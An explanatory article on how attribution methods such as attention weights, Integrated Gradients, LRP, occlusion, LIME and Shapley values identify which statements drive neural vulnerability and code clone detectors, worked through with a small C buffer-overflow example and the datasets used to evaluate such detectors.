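# Which program statements drive the predictions of vulnerability and clone detectors

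## What do these detectors do, and what does it mean for a statement to drive a prediction?

A neural vulnerability detector takes a piece of source code, usually a single function, and labels it vulnerable or safe. A neural code clone detector takes two pieces and labels them as clones, meaning that both do the same job, or as non-clones. Both kinds of detector learn from large collections of labelled code and typically return only a label and a probability. A developer who is told that a hundred-line function is vulnerable, with probability 0.93, still has to find the flaw. Researchers therefore study which statements drive the prediction. A statement is one complete instruction, such as an assignment, a call or a return, though many studies approximate it by a line of source code.

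### The two tasks

*Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras et al., 2025) defines the vulnerability task as ŷ = f(φ(z); θ). The source text is z, φ turns it into numbers, f is the model with its learned parameters θ, and the predicted label ŷ is 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. In *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of benchmarks for models of code, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) count code as vulnerable if it has any defect that an attacker might use, such as leaking resources or using memory after releasing it.

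Most vulnerability detectors give a yes-or-no answer. In the survey *Direction for Detection*, Ristea, McFadden and colleagues examined 87 detectors that were highly cited as of September 2025. They found that 86% label code as vulnerable or not (four of these detectors also predict the kind of weakness), and that 63% take one function and return one label for it. Four of the 87 take a function and return lines. With most of the others, users have to recover line-level information from the model afterwards.

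Clone detection has an older vocabulary, which sorts clones into four types. Pinku, Mondal and Roy (2024), in *On the Use of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Clone Detection*, give them as follows:

- Type 1: the fragments differ only in white space and comments.
- Type 2: they also differ in the names of identifiers and in literal values.
- Type 3: one fragment has extra, missing or modified statements.
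- Type 4: the fragments do the same thing but differ in syntax. These are the semantic clones.

One example of a Type 4 pair, or semantic clone, is a factorial function in Java written once with a loop and once with recursion. The two versions differ at n = 0, where the loop returns 1 and the recursion returns 0, so programs described as doing the same thing may not agree on every input. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) uses Rice's theorem, a basic result of computability theory, to conclude that no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so every detector of semantic clones is an approximation.

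### A running example

The following C function is short enough to follow by eye.

```c
1  void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src) {
2      size_t n = strlen(src);
3      if (u == NULL) return;
4      strcpy(u->name, src);
5      log_event("name set", n); }
```

The field `u->name` is a fixed buffer of 16 bytes. Line 2 measures the source string, line 3 returns if there is no user record to write to, line 4 copies the string into the buffer, and line 5 logs the event. The library function `strcpy` copies everything up to and including the zero byte that ends the string, so a string of 16 characters or more runs past the end of the buffer. MITRE's *CWE-120* describes this weakness, the "classic buffer overflow", in which a program copies input into a buffer without checking the input's size. It is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public, numbered list of kinds of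 software weakness. The function already has the length from line 2 but never checks it. Adding `if (n >= sizeof u->name) return;` before the copy would prevent the overflow.

### How code reaches the model

A neural network computes with numbers, so researchers must first convert the text of `set_name` into another form, usually a sequence of tokens or a graph.

CodeBERT, introduced by Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), reads text that a tokenizer has split into tokens, which are words, symbols and fragments of words. *LineVD* (Hin, Kan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the name `add_one`, which may split into `add`, `_` and `one`. A single statement therefore often becomes ten or more tokens. The model puts a special marker in front of the sequence and passes everything through 12 layers, each of which updates every token's vector using information from all the others. The marker's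 final vector, 768 numbers long, serves as a summary of the whole input.

Two properties of CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters, bear on which statements drive its predictions. First, its input window holds only 512 tokens. Hin and colleagues found that vulnerable functions in one large C and C++ dataset average 95 lines, and a function of that length overflows the window even at six tokens a line. The tokenizer usually drops the excess, so the statements in it cannot affect the prediction. Second, Feng and colleagues pre-trained CodeBERT on Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go, but not on C, the language of much of the code in most vulnerability datasets. A CodeBERT detector's training on `strcpy` therefore comes largely from the later, task-specific stage.

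CodeT5 also takes tokens as input, but adds a decoder that can generate text. *A Syntax-Guided Multi-Task Learning Approach for Turducken-Style Code Generation* (2023) lists C among CodeT5's eight pre-training languages. Two of the model's four pre-training tasks concern identifiers, the names that programmers choose. In one task, the model marks which tokens are identifiers, and in the other it restores the identifiers after all of them have been masked.

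The alternative is to give the model a graph. A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, whose inner nodes are constructs (code elements such as conditionals, loops and parameter lists) and whose leaves are tokens. In the tree for `set_name`, line 3 becomes a conditional node with the comparison and the return beneath it. A dependence graph instead has one node per statement, with data links from a statement to those that use its data and control links from a condition to the statements whose execution depends on it. Here line 2 has a data link to line 5, which uses `n`, and line 3 has control links to lines 4 and 5, which run only if the pointer is not null. No path connects line 2 to line 4 because the measured length does not affect the copy, so the flaw appears in the graph as a missing connection. This may be difficult to capture for any method that scores the statements that are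 present.

*Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential detector of this sort. Its graph joins the nodes of the syntax tree with four kinds of edge, for syntax, control flow, data flow and token order. Each node starts with a vector that encodes its text and type. In each of several rounds, the model updates every node's vector with the sum of information from its neighbours along each kind of edge, so after three rounds the vector reflects code up to three links away. Further layers condense the node vectors into one number between 0 and 1.

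With CodeBERT the last step is a small classifier on top of the summary vector. It produces two raw scores, s₀ for safe and s₁ for vulnerable, and the softmax function converts them into a probability:

p(vulnerable) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁))

Fine-tuning means training the classifier, and usually the network beneath it, on labelled functions until p is high for the vulnerable ones and low for the rest. A cut-off, commonly 0.5, turns p into a label. Researchers use "a statement's influence" to mean its effect on p or on one of the raw scores. The label is a poor measure of influence because a large change in p may leave it unchanged.

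A clone detector takes two code fragments as input, so it needs an extra step to combine them. As Kitsios and colleagues describe, CodeBERT receives both fragments in one sequence with a separator between them and computes one vector for the pair. ASTNN, a model that works on syntax trees, encodes each fragment separately and subtracts one vector from the other. In both models, the effect of a statement depends on the other fragment, so the same loop may strongly affect the prediction for one pair and barely affect it for another.

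Accuracy in this generation of models varied a great deal by task. In 2021 Lu and colleagues reported that CodeBERT classified 62.1% of functions correctly on a vulnerability benchmark, barely ahead of a plain convolutional network at 60.7%. On a clone benchmark, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed clones and false alarms) of 96.5. *CodeT5+* (2023) reported 65.8% for CodeT5 on the same vulnerability task. These figures are dated because work on detectors has since moved towards large language models, which made up 46% of the approaches in the papers Ristea and colleagues reviewed from 2024 and 2025.

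### The datasets and their labels

Six datasets supply much of the evidence:

- BigVul, from Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, links entries in the public CVE register of known vulnerabilities to the code changes that fixed them, and holds about 10,000 vulnerable and 177,000 non-vulnerable functions.
- Devign is also the name of the dataset behind Zhou and colleagues' model; the public version has 27,318 C functions from QEMU, an emulator, and FFmpeg, a video toolkit, out of a hand-labelling effort of some 600 hours.
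- PrimeVul, which Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) present in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, merges and cleans earlier collections into 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions, including 5,480 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version.
- Juliet is artificial code: according to NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++*, the agency wrote it to assess static analysis tools, with one target type of flaw per test case, and NIST's *Juliet C/C++ 1.3 with extra support* lists 64,099 cases.
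- BigCloneBench has 8.6 million clone pairs of Java code that implement 43 functionalities, though researchers dispute its fitness for training models.
- SemanticCloneBench treats two correct answers to the same question on the programming site Stack Overflow as a clone pair, and offers 1,000 such pairs in each of four languages.

The function labels in BigVul and similar datasets come from security fixes. The curators collect commits (recorded changes to a code base) that repair a known vulnerability. They label the old version of each changed function vulnerable, and they label the new version safe, along with the functions that the commit didn't change. Ding and colleagues object that fixes often alter surrounding code as well. They report that 25% of the "vulnerable" labels in BigVul are correct, a figure from earlier work, and 24% of those in Devign, based on a sample of 50 functions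 that three of them checked by hand. PrimeVul has stricter rules. One labels a function vulnerable if it is the only function that the commit changed, and 86% of the labels in a sample were correct. Another uses the expert description of the vulnerability, and 92% were correct.

To judge whether a detector relies on the right statements, researchers need labels for lines as well as functions. *Detect-Localize-Repair* (2022), which uses CodeT5 for debugging, defines a function as buggy if at least one of its lines is buggy. In practice, the line labels come from the same commits as the function labels, and the simplest rule is to label the lines that the fix deleted or altered. *Learning to Focus* (2025) uses these changed lines from 6,443 training pairs in PrimeVul to teach a model which regions of a function to focus on.

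This rule fails on the natural repair of `set_name`, which only inserts a length check between lines 3 and 4 and so leaves no changed line in the old version to label. For such cases, Hin and colleagues use a second rule from earlier work, under which existing lines that depend on an added line, through data or control, also count as vulnerable. As worded, this rule marks lines 4 and 5 of `set_name`, since both now run only if the check passes, so the harmless logging call is labeled vulnerable. In Hin and colleagues' worked example, a timer bug in the Linux kernel, the dependence runs the other way. The extra lines marked there are those the added line depends on, namely two assignments that supply its operands and the condition that guards it. Read that way, the rule marks lines 2 and 3 of `set_name` and omits the `strcpy` call. If the maintainer had instead replaced `strcpy` with a copying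 function that respects a limit, line 4 would have changed and the first rule would have marked it. Ground-truth lines therefore depend on how somebody repaired the code, even when the flaw is the same, so they are good evidence about the flaw but can miss it.

### What "important" can mean

Calling a statement in `set_name` important can mean that it influences a particular model, that it helps cause the vulnerability, or that statements of its kind usually carry weight. People easily confuse these meanings, and a statement can be important in one sense but not another.

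A statement can influence a detector's prediction without causing the vulnerability. Suppose a detector gives `set_name` a 0.90 probability of being vulnerable, 0.85 with line 4 blanked out, and 0.40 with line 3 blanked out. (These numbers are invented but plausible.) The null check in line 3 influences this prediction more than line 4 does, perhaps because functions that test pointers were often vulnerable in the training data. But the overflow happens in line 4. Deleting line 3 would make the function worse, since it could then try to write through a null pointer, even though blanking it out lowers the predicted probability. The prediction "vulnerable" is still correct. Pintore and colleagues show a similar real case, in which a CodeBERT detector correctly flagged a function from BigVul. Lines 3 and 5 drove the prediction, but the vulnerable line in the ground truth was line 4.

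How much a statement influences a prediction depends on the trained network, and an equally accurate network may give the same statements different influence. The cause of a vulnerability depends on the program, not the detector, but it can't always be traced to a single line. In `set_name`, the cause could be considered either the copy or the missing check, which has no line number.

With clones, the cause is even more spread out. In the factorial pair of Pinku and colleagues, the two Java versions are equivalent because of how the multiplication, the stopping condition and the loop or recursive call work together. Changing the multiplication to an addition in one version would end the equivalence. Both versions open with the same line, which declares a public function called `factorial` that takes an integer and returns a long integer. A detector could label the pair correctly from that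 line alone. Renaming one function would then change the prediction without changing either program's behaviour.

A construct's usual weight is an average over many functions. To compute it, a researcher has to sort statements into kinds, which takes some judgement. When Hin and colleagues examined which kinds of statement their own model handled best, they separated calls to the C standard library from all other calls, because a model that sees a single function has access only to the name and arguments of any outside function. Under that scheme, `strlen` and `strcpy` are in one group and `log_event` is in another. Suppose that conditionals have an average score of 0.30 over a dataset and library calls have an average of 0.20. The `strcpy` call in `set_name` might still outweigh the null check, because individual functions can differ from the average. The ranking also depends on whether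 weight is measured in total or per occurrence. A function has one signature but may contain twenty calls, so calls can carry the most weight in total while the signature carries the most per occurrence.

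## How do attribution methods turn a prediction into a score for each statement?

An attribution method takes one prediction of a trained detector and gives each part of the input an importance score, a number that measures its influence on that prediction. When the input is text, the parts are usually tokens, and a second rule combines the token scores into one score per statement. To compare types of statement, such as conditionals, loops and calls, researchers need another rule for pooling the statement scores over a dataset. Some of the choices made in these steps can change which statement of `set_name` ranks first.

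In the formulas below, F(x) is the detector's output for the input x, either the probability p or one of the raw scores used to compute it.

### Attention weights

In each layer of CodeBERT, attention weights set how much information a token's vector takes from every other token. A layer has 12 attention heads that work in parallel. From each token's vector, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

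αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query vector. The weights that one token gives always add up to 1. The head then adds together the value vectors of all tokens in those proportions.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022), in *LineVul*, used these weights to point at vulnerable lines. LineVul is a CodeBERT detector. Once it has labelled a function vulnerable, the procedure adds up the attention for each token, adds the token scores within each line, and sorts the lines:

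score(j) = Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢⱼ (over all heads h and all tokens i)

This is the attention that token j receives. The direction of the sum matters, because the attention that a token gives comes to exactly 12 for every token in a layer with 12 heads, which would make all tokens equally important. (The formula that Pintore and colleagues print has this defect if one reads it literally.)

The formula doesn't specify which layer to use. Fu and Tantithamthavorn describe summing over all 12 layers, while Pintore and colleagues describe the same method as using only the first. When Pintore and colleagues compared the first and last layers, first-layer scores agreed slightly better with the ground-truth lines in seven of eight detectors.

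Rahman and Sharmin (2022), in *Explaining CodeBERT's prediction for Vulnerability Detection using Markov chain and Integrated Gradient*, score each input token using the attention weights from all the layers. They argue against using only the last layer, layer 12, because the vectors have become similar by then, each having absorbed information from many tokens. A large weight on the position of `strcpy` therefore also reflects other tokens. The classifier's only input is the final vector of the marker at the start of the sequence. The method starts with the weights that this marker gives to the other tokens in the last layer, averaged over the heads, and works downwards. At each layer, every token keeps half of its score and passes the other half to the tokens it attended to, in proportion to the weights.

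*If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024) calls summed attention a coarse heuristic, good for ranking lines by suspicion but not for estimating the probability that a given line is vulnerable. It instead trains a second model on the attention patterns, which turns attribution into a supervised learning problem.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient of F with respect to an input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. A token enters CodeBERT as a vector of 768 numbers, so there are 768 gradients per token to combine. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, who compared ten explanation methods on vulnerability detectors, multiply each input number by its gradient and add up the products:

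score(t) = Σₖ xₜₖ · ∂F/∂xₜₖ

A related method, saliency, takes the absolute value of the gradients, which discards the direction of the influence.

The gradients depend on whether F is the probability or a raw score. By the softmax formula, the gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of s₁ − s₀. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. It is the same for every token in a function, so it doesn't change the ranking within the function. But averaging gradients of p over a dataset gives very little weight to the functions that the detector is most confident about.

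A more basic weakness of gradients is that they can be zero for an input that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. A real network can be flat in the same way around a token that it depends on heavily.

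Their solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path instead of taking them at one point. The path starts from a baseline x′, an input that should carry no information, and runs in a straight line to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the position along the path. To approximate the integral, one averages the gradient at m evenly spaced points and multiplies the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

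The method satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the detector gives `set_name` a probability of 0.90 and the baseline 0.10, the token scores add up to 0.80. Users can check their calculations against this total. The total depends on the baseline, so with a baseline probability of 0.40, the scores for the same tokens would add up to 0.50.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is near zero. For text, they recommend replacing each token with a vector of zeros, although no real text corresponds to that input. Pintore and colleagues give the example of a sequence of only padding tokens, the filler that brings short inputs up to full length. A detector trained on functions has never had to classify such a sequence, so its output for that baseline needs checking.

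An empty program may seem a more natural baseline for code, but it gives a score of zero to every token it shares with the input. Suppose the baseline for `set_name` keeps the signature and closing brace and replaces the body with padding. Then xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every token of the signature, so the signature's score is zero regardless of how the detector uses it. A study with this baseline would find that signatures don't affect predictions, purely because of the choice of baseline.

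The straight line from the baseline to the input is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains that other paths satisfy the same formal requirements, except possibly symmetry, which is the requirement that two inputs with the same role and the same values get equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees symmetry.

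### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the tokens. In an ordinary layer, neuron j adds up contributions aᵢwᵢⱼ from the neurons below it, where a is a neuron's activation and w is the weight of the connection. Relevance R flows back in the same proportions:

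Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₘ aₘwₘⱼ) · Rⱼ

If a neuron has relevance 0.9 and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. With contributions of 3 and −1, they receive 1.35 and −0.45. When the contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum produces very large scores, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator.

Transformers need extra rules because an attention layer multiplies attention weights by value vectors. Both depend on the input, and the formula above doesn't cover how to divide the credit between them. Pintore and colleagues used AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention layers. Using LRP thus means choosing propagation rules. Sundararajan and colleagues object that such rules depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. They construct two small networks that give the same output for every input, but LRP assigns different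 scores in each.

DeepLift, which often appears alongside LRP in studies of detectors, also passes scores backwards. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, so it needs a baseline as well.

### Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Occlusion treats the detector as a black box. Remove or mask part i, run the detector again, and record the drop:

score(i) = F(x) − F(x without i)

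With the invented figures for `set_name`, removing line 3, the null check, lowers p from 0.90 to 0.40, so the check scores 0.50. Removing line 4, the copy, lowers p to 0.85, so the copy scores 0.05. The method scores whole statements directly, so there are no token scores to combine.

It is unclear what should replace a removed statement. Deleting a line shifts everything after it, and in a function longer than CodeBERT's 512-token window, it also brings new code into the window. The change in p then combines the effect of removing the line with the effect of adding that code. Mask tokens can preserve the positions, but a function full of them may be unlike anything in the detector's fine-tuning data. Sundararajan and colleagues note more generally that the output may drop simply because the altered input is unnatural. Removing an `if` header while leaving its body can also produce code that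 no longer parses, which a detector that takes a syntax tree as input can't process.

Redundant statements are another difficulty. If a function contains two unsafe copies and either is enough to keep p at 0.90, removing only one leaves p unchanged, so both score zero.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many parts at once. It makes random variants of the function, each with some parts missing, and obtains the detector's output for each. It then fits a linear model by choosing the weights w that minimise

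Σ_z π(z) · [F(z) − (w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)]²

In a variant z, zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing, and π(z) gives more weight to variants closer to the original. The fitted wᵢ is the score of part i. The user chooses the replacement for missing parts, the width of the neighbourhood and the number of variants. Different random variants can give different scores for the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the neighbourhood may lie entirely in a flat region of F, where LIME fails in the same way as the gradient.

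Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the n parts of the input. For each subset S of the parts, v(S) is the detector's output when only those parts are present. The score of part i is its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

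where S runs over the subsets that leave out i. Suppose that in `set_name` only lines 3 and 4 can go missing, and that p is 0.30 without both. If line 3 arrives first, it raises p from 0.30 to 0.85. If it arrives second, it raises p from 0.40 to 0.90. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.55 and 0.50, or 0.525. Line 4 gets the average of 0.10 and 0.05, or 0.075. Together they account for the full 0.60 between 0.30 and 0.90, which the occlusion scores of 0.50 and 0.05 do not. In the case of the two redundant copies, Shapley values split the credit where occlusion gives none.

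SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) makes the calculation practical. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, SHAP uses LIME's regression but changes the weights π so that the fitted coefficients approximate Shapley values. SHAP still requires a choice of what to replace a missing part with.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both divide a total exactly among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". A detector that predicts "vulnerable" only when two statements occur together is a similar case.

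The methods differ greatly in cost. A forward pass runs the network from input to output, and a backward pass computes gradients or relevance.

| Method | Passes for one function | Needs the network's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Summed attention | 1 forward | yes |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward | yes |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward with altered rules | yes |
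| Occlusion | 1 forward, plus 1 per part | no |
| LIME and SHAP | 1 forward per sampled variant | no |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ forward for n parts | no |

`set_name` has 47 tokens before the tokenizer splits any names, so computing exact Shapley values for them would take about 140 trillion passes. Computing them for its five lines instead takes 32 passes.

### Do attention weights measure influence?

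Many studies of code models rely on attention weights, which take little extra computation because the model already produces them. Critics reply that the weight αᵢⱼ describes how vectors are mixed inside one head, which may have little to do with the output. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 for older recurrent networks, in which a token can also affect the output through the recurrent state and the memory cell. In natural-language processing, the 2019 paper "Attention is not explanation" drew the reply "Attention is not not explanation" within the year, and *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) still cites both.

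Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, take up the objection for CodeBERT. They rewrite a head's contribution to token i as

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is token j's vector after the head's value and output transformations. The contribution depends on two factors, and a token with a high weight contributes almost nothing if f(xⱼ) is close to zero. They therefore measure the length of the product, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, which they call the scaled transformation norm.

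Saad and Sharma computed attention weights and scaled norms, which also account for the size of each token's transformed vector, on 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets. The markers at the start and end of the sequence had the highest average attention weights, but they contributed less than identifiers and punctuation when measured by scaled norm. Their explanation is that weights must add up to 1, so a head with no useful token to attend to puts its weight on the markers, whose transformed vectors are small. Treating raw weights as influence therefore overstates the markers' contribution.

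They also tested how well each measure matches the syntax tree. For every head, they took the token pairs with a weight above 0.3 and calculated the percentage that shared a parent in the tree. On Python, the best head in layer 2 reached 83.4% with scaled norms and 54.8% with raw weights, and the best in layer 4 reached 76.7% and 38.8%. In the first layer, which Pintore and colleagues associate with LineVul, agreement was 2.6 times as high with scaled norms as with raw weights. Raw weights did slightly better in layers 3 and 7. The paper lists layer 10 both as a layer where raw weights did better and as one where scaled norms did.

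These results show that raw weights omit much of what a head computes. They don't establish that scaled norms measure influence on a prediction, because the model was pre-trained CodeBERT with no detection task, and agreement with a syntax tree doesn't imply an effect on p. Scaled norms also describe only one layer at a time. Neither raw weights nor scaled norms have a sign or refer to a label, so they can't distinguish a token that pushes the prediction towards "vulnerable" from one that pushes it towards "safe". Rahman and Sharmin multiply their chained attention by Integrated Gradients partly for this reason.

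*Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023) argues that attention can serve as a direct explanation because it is the primary mechanism of a transformer, whereas researchers apply gradient methods after the fact. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because a mechanism can be essential to a computation even if its intermediate numbers don't measure influence.

The other reply is that attention works in practice for finding vulnerable lines. Fu and Tantithamthavorn ranked the lines of BigVul functions that LineVul had correctly flagged. Attention placed at least one vulnerable line in the top ten for 65% of the functions, compared with 52% to 58% for five methods based on gradients, DeepLift or SHAP. The median number of harmless lines ranked above the first vulnerable line was one for attention and three or four for the other methods. But this test measures how well a method locates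 vulnerable lines. If a detector bases its prediction on harmless lines, an accurate attribution method should rank those lines first and do badly on the test. The 65% is therefore a good reason to use attention to find vulnerable lines in data like BigVul, but only weak evidence that the top lines drove the prediction.

### From tokens to statements

Most methods so far give every token a score, and there are three common ways to combine the scores within a line. Fu and Tantithamthavorn add them, as do Pintore and colleagues. Rahman and Sharmin average them. A third option is to keep only the highest score.

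Choosing to sum or average token scores can reverse the ranking of two lines, even when the detector stays the same. For example, one line may have twelve tokens that score 0.02 each, and another may have three tokens that score 0.06 each. The longer line ranks higher by sum (0.24 versus 0.18), but the shorter line ranks higher by average (0.06 versus 0.02).

Summing token scores favours long lines, even when the scores are pure noise. In `set_name`, the signature has 14 tokens before names are split, while the other lines have eight or nine. If every token had the same score, the signature would rank first. Averaging can penalise long lines instead, because the commas and brackets in a long call dilute the score of a single influential name. Splitting that name into more pieces also changes how much it is diluted.

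With Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, summing a line's token scores is well justified. The scores of all tokens add up to the total change in the output, so a line's sum is its share of that change, and averaging loses this meaning. Attention weights don't add up to the change in the output, so this reason for summing doesn't apply to them.

Evidence for keeping only the highest score comes from related tasks. *FLARE* (2026) uses a trained model to give each small unit of code a suspicion score, then passes line scores to a language model that repairs the code. Using the maximum instead of the average raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 59.43% to 65.14% on one benchmark and from 62.54% to 69.65% on another. The paper attributes this to the maximum preserving the strong signal from a single faulty unit. *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple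 Instance Learning* (2025) uses the maximum inside its model to capture local signs, such as a misused variable or library function, and the average to represent the statement as a whole. However, both systems train on the combined values or feed them to another model, and neither tests which rule best reflects a fixed detector's own prediction.

Integrated Gradients, LRP, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values can all give negative scores to parts of the code that push the detector towards "safe". If one token in a line scores +0.30 and another scores −0.28, the signed sum is 0.02 and the absolute sum is 0.58. The signed sum shows how far the line moved the prediction overall, but the absolute sum is a better guide to whether the detector used the line at all.

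*Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski, 2025) uses Integrated Gradients for LineVul because saliency and DeepLift produced only positive scores on that model. It counts every line with a positive total as contributing to the prediction, so a line scoring 0.001 counts as much as a line scoring 0.5. Pintore and colleagues repeated their analysis with absolute values and got very similar results, so the sign may matter less for averages over a test set than for a single function.

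LineVul splits the token sequence at each newline, which is easy but makes the scores depend on code layout. If a programmer spreads the signature of `set_name` over three lines, its sum is split into three smaller ones, and the signature may no longer rank first. Line 3 has the reverse problem because its condition and return statement share a single score.

*SPLASH* (2026), which locates security flaws in generated code, avoids this by using the syntax tree to assign tokens to statements, separating the header of an `if` or a loop from its body. It then adds up the positive token scores in each statement and ignores the negative ones. It assigns white space to the statement that follows, which is useful for flaws like the one in `set_name` because a score caused by a missing check tends to fall on the white space or the first token at the point where the check belongs. A score in the gap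 between lines 3 and 4 would therefore go to the `strcpy` call.

Whatever unit is scored, the output is a ranking with no natural cut-off. Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues point out in *LocVul* that a reviewer working down such a list cannot tell how many lines are vulnerable or when to stop. They instead train a separate model to write out the vulnerable lines. Other methods return a set of statements that is enough to determine the prediction, so the reviewer also knows where to stop.

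### From statements to constructs

A researcher has to map each token to a program construct and pool the scores over many functions before concluding that conditionals matter more than calls.

Mapping token scores to constructs is ambiguous because constructs nest. In line 3 of `set_name`, the token `u` is in a comparison inside a conditional inside the function body. If each construct's score includes everything inside it, tokens are counted more than once, and a loop around half the function gets about half the total. Assigning each token only to its innermost statement avoids the double counting, but a loop's score then covers only its header.

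Saad and Sharma sort tokens into keywords, identifiers, literals, operators and special symbols. This avoids the problem of nesting but doesn't distinguish loops from conditionals. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) groups attention by syntactic type. *Multi-context Attention Fusion Neural Network for Software Vulnerability Identification* (2021) uses a detector that assigns attention weights to paths through the syntax tree. It then passes these weights to the nodes, according to how many paths overlap at each one, and from the nodes to lines.

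Pooling raises the question of how to correct for frequency and length. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 functions produces the following invented figures:

| Construct | Occurrences | Tokens in each | Total score | Score per occurrence | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9,000 | 9 | 1,215 | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| Conditionals | 4,000 | 8 | 800 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| Signatures | 1,000 | 14 | 280 | 0.280 | 0.020 |

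Calls have the highest total score, and signatures have the highest score per occurrence. Signatures lead partly because they are long, and conditionals score highest per token. A claim that one construct "matters most" therefore means little unless the author specifies whether the scores are totals, averages per occurrence or averages per token.

Two further corrections, for function length and truncation, are easy to miss. Under completeness, the scores in a 95-line function add up to roughly the same total as those in a five-line function, so each statement gets less, and constructs typical of long functions look weak. Dividing each score by the average for its function removes most of this effect. In Pintore and colleagues' experiments, 426 of 1,055 vulnerable functions were too long for the input window. Counting the statements beyond the cut as occurrences with a score of zero lowers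 the score of any construct that tends to come late in a function, but almost never affects signatures, which come first.

### Scoring larger units from the start

Choosing parts of the input larger than tokens before running the method can also avoid the need to combine token scores into statement scores. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (December 2025), Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues introduced FeatureSHAP, which computes Shapley values for meaningful pieces of the input, called features. They argue that developers don't reason one token at a time, and that scores scattered over fragments of words are hard to act on.

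For source code, a parser first splits the function into its declaration and its top-level statements. For `set_name`, this gives five features: the signature and the four statements of the body. The method then removes different combinations of features and runs the model on what is left. It compares each new output with the original and scores their similarity from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). It uses these scores to estimate each feature's Shapley value.

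In Vitale and colleagues' example, treating a 200-token input as eight features reduces the number of combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. Sampling combinations at random can reduce the computation further. To compute exact values, Vitale and colleagues excluded inputs with more than 12 features. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

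Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP on code generation and code summarization, using three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4.1-nano, but did not test it on vulnerability or clone detectors. The comparison step would be simpler for a detector because one could use the change in p directly. This would also show whether removing a statement raises or lowers p. A similarity measure loses that information, since it scores a change from 0.90 to 0.95 the same as a change from 0.90 to 0.85.

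Larger units make the scores coarser. A top-level loop with a forty-line body is a single feature, so an unsafe copy inside it shares one score with the loop's header and the rest of the body. A user could divide the loop further, but each extra feature doubles the number of combinations that an exact calculation must evaluate.

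## How can one find the smallest set of statements that decides a prediction?

A developer can use a ranking to decide which lines to read first. The ranking does not show which lines would have been enough for the detector to give the same label, or which ones would have to change for the label to change. Statements affect the label together, and one score per statement cannot record their combined effect.

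Two toy detectors show the problem. Both check a function only for two library calls, A and B, and output 1 for "vulnerable" or 0 for "safe". The either-detector outputs 1 if the function contains at least one of the calls, as a crude tool might flag any use of `strcpy` or `strcat`. The both-detector outputs 1 only if the function contains both, as a crude test for use of freed memory might require one call that frees memory and another that reads it. Each detector is given a function that contains both A and B.

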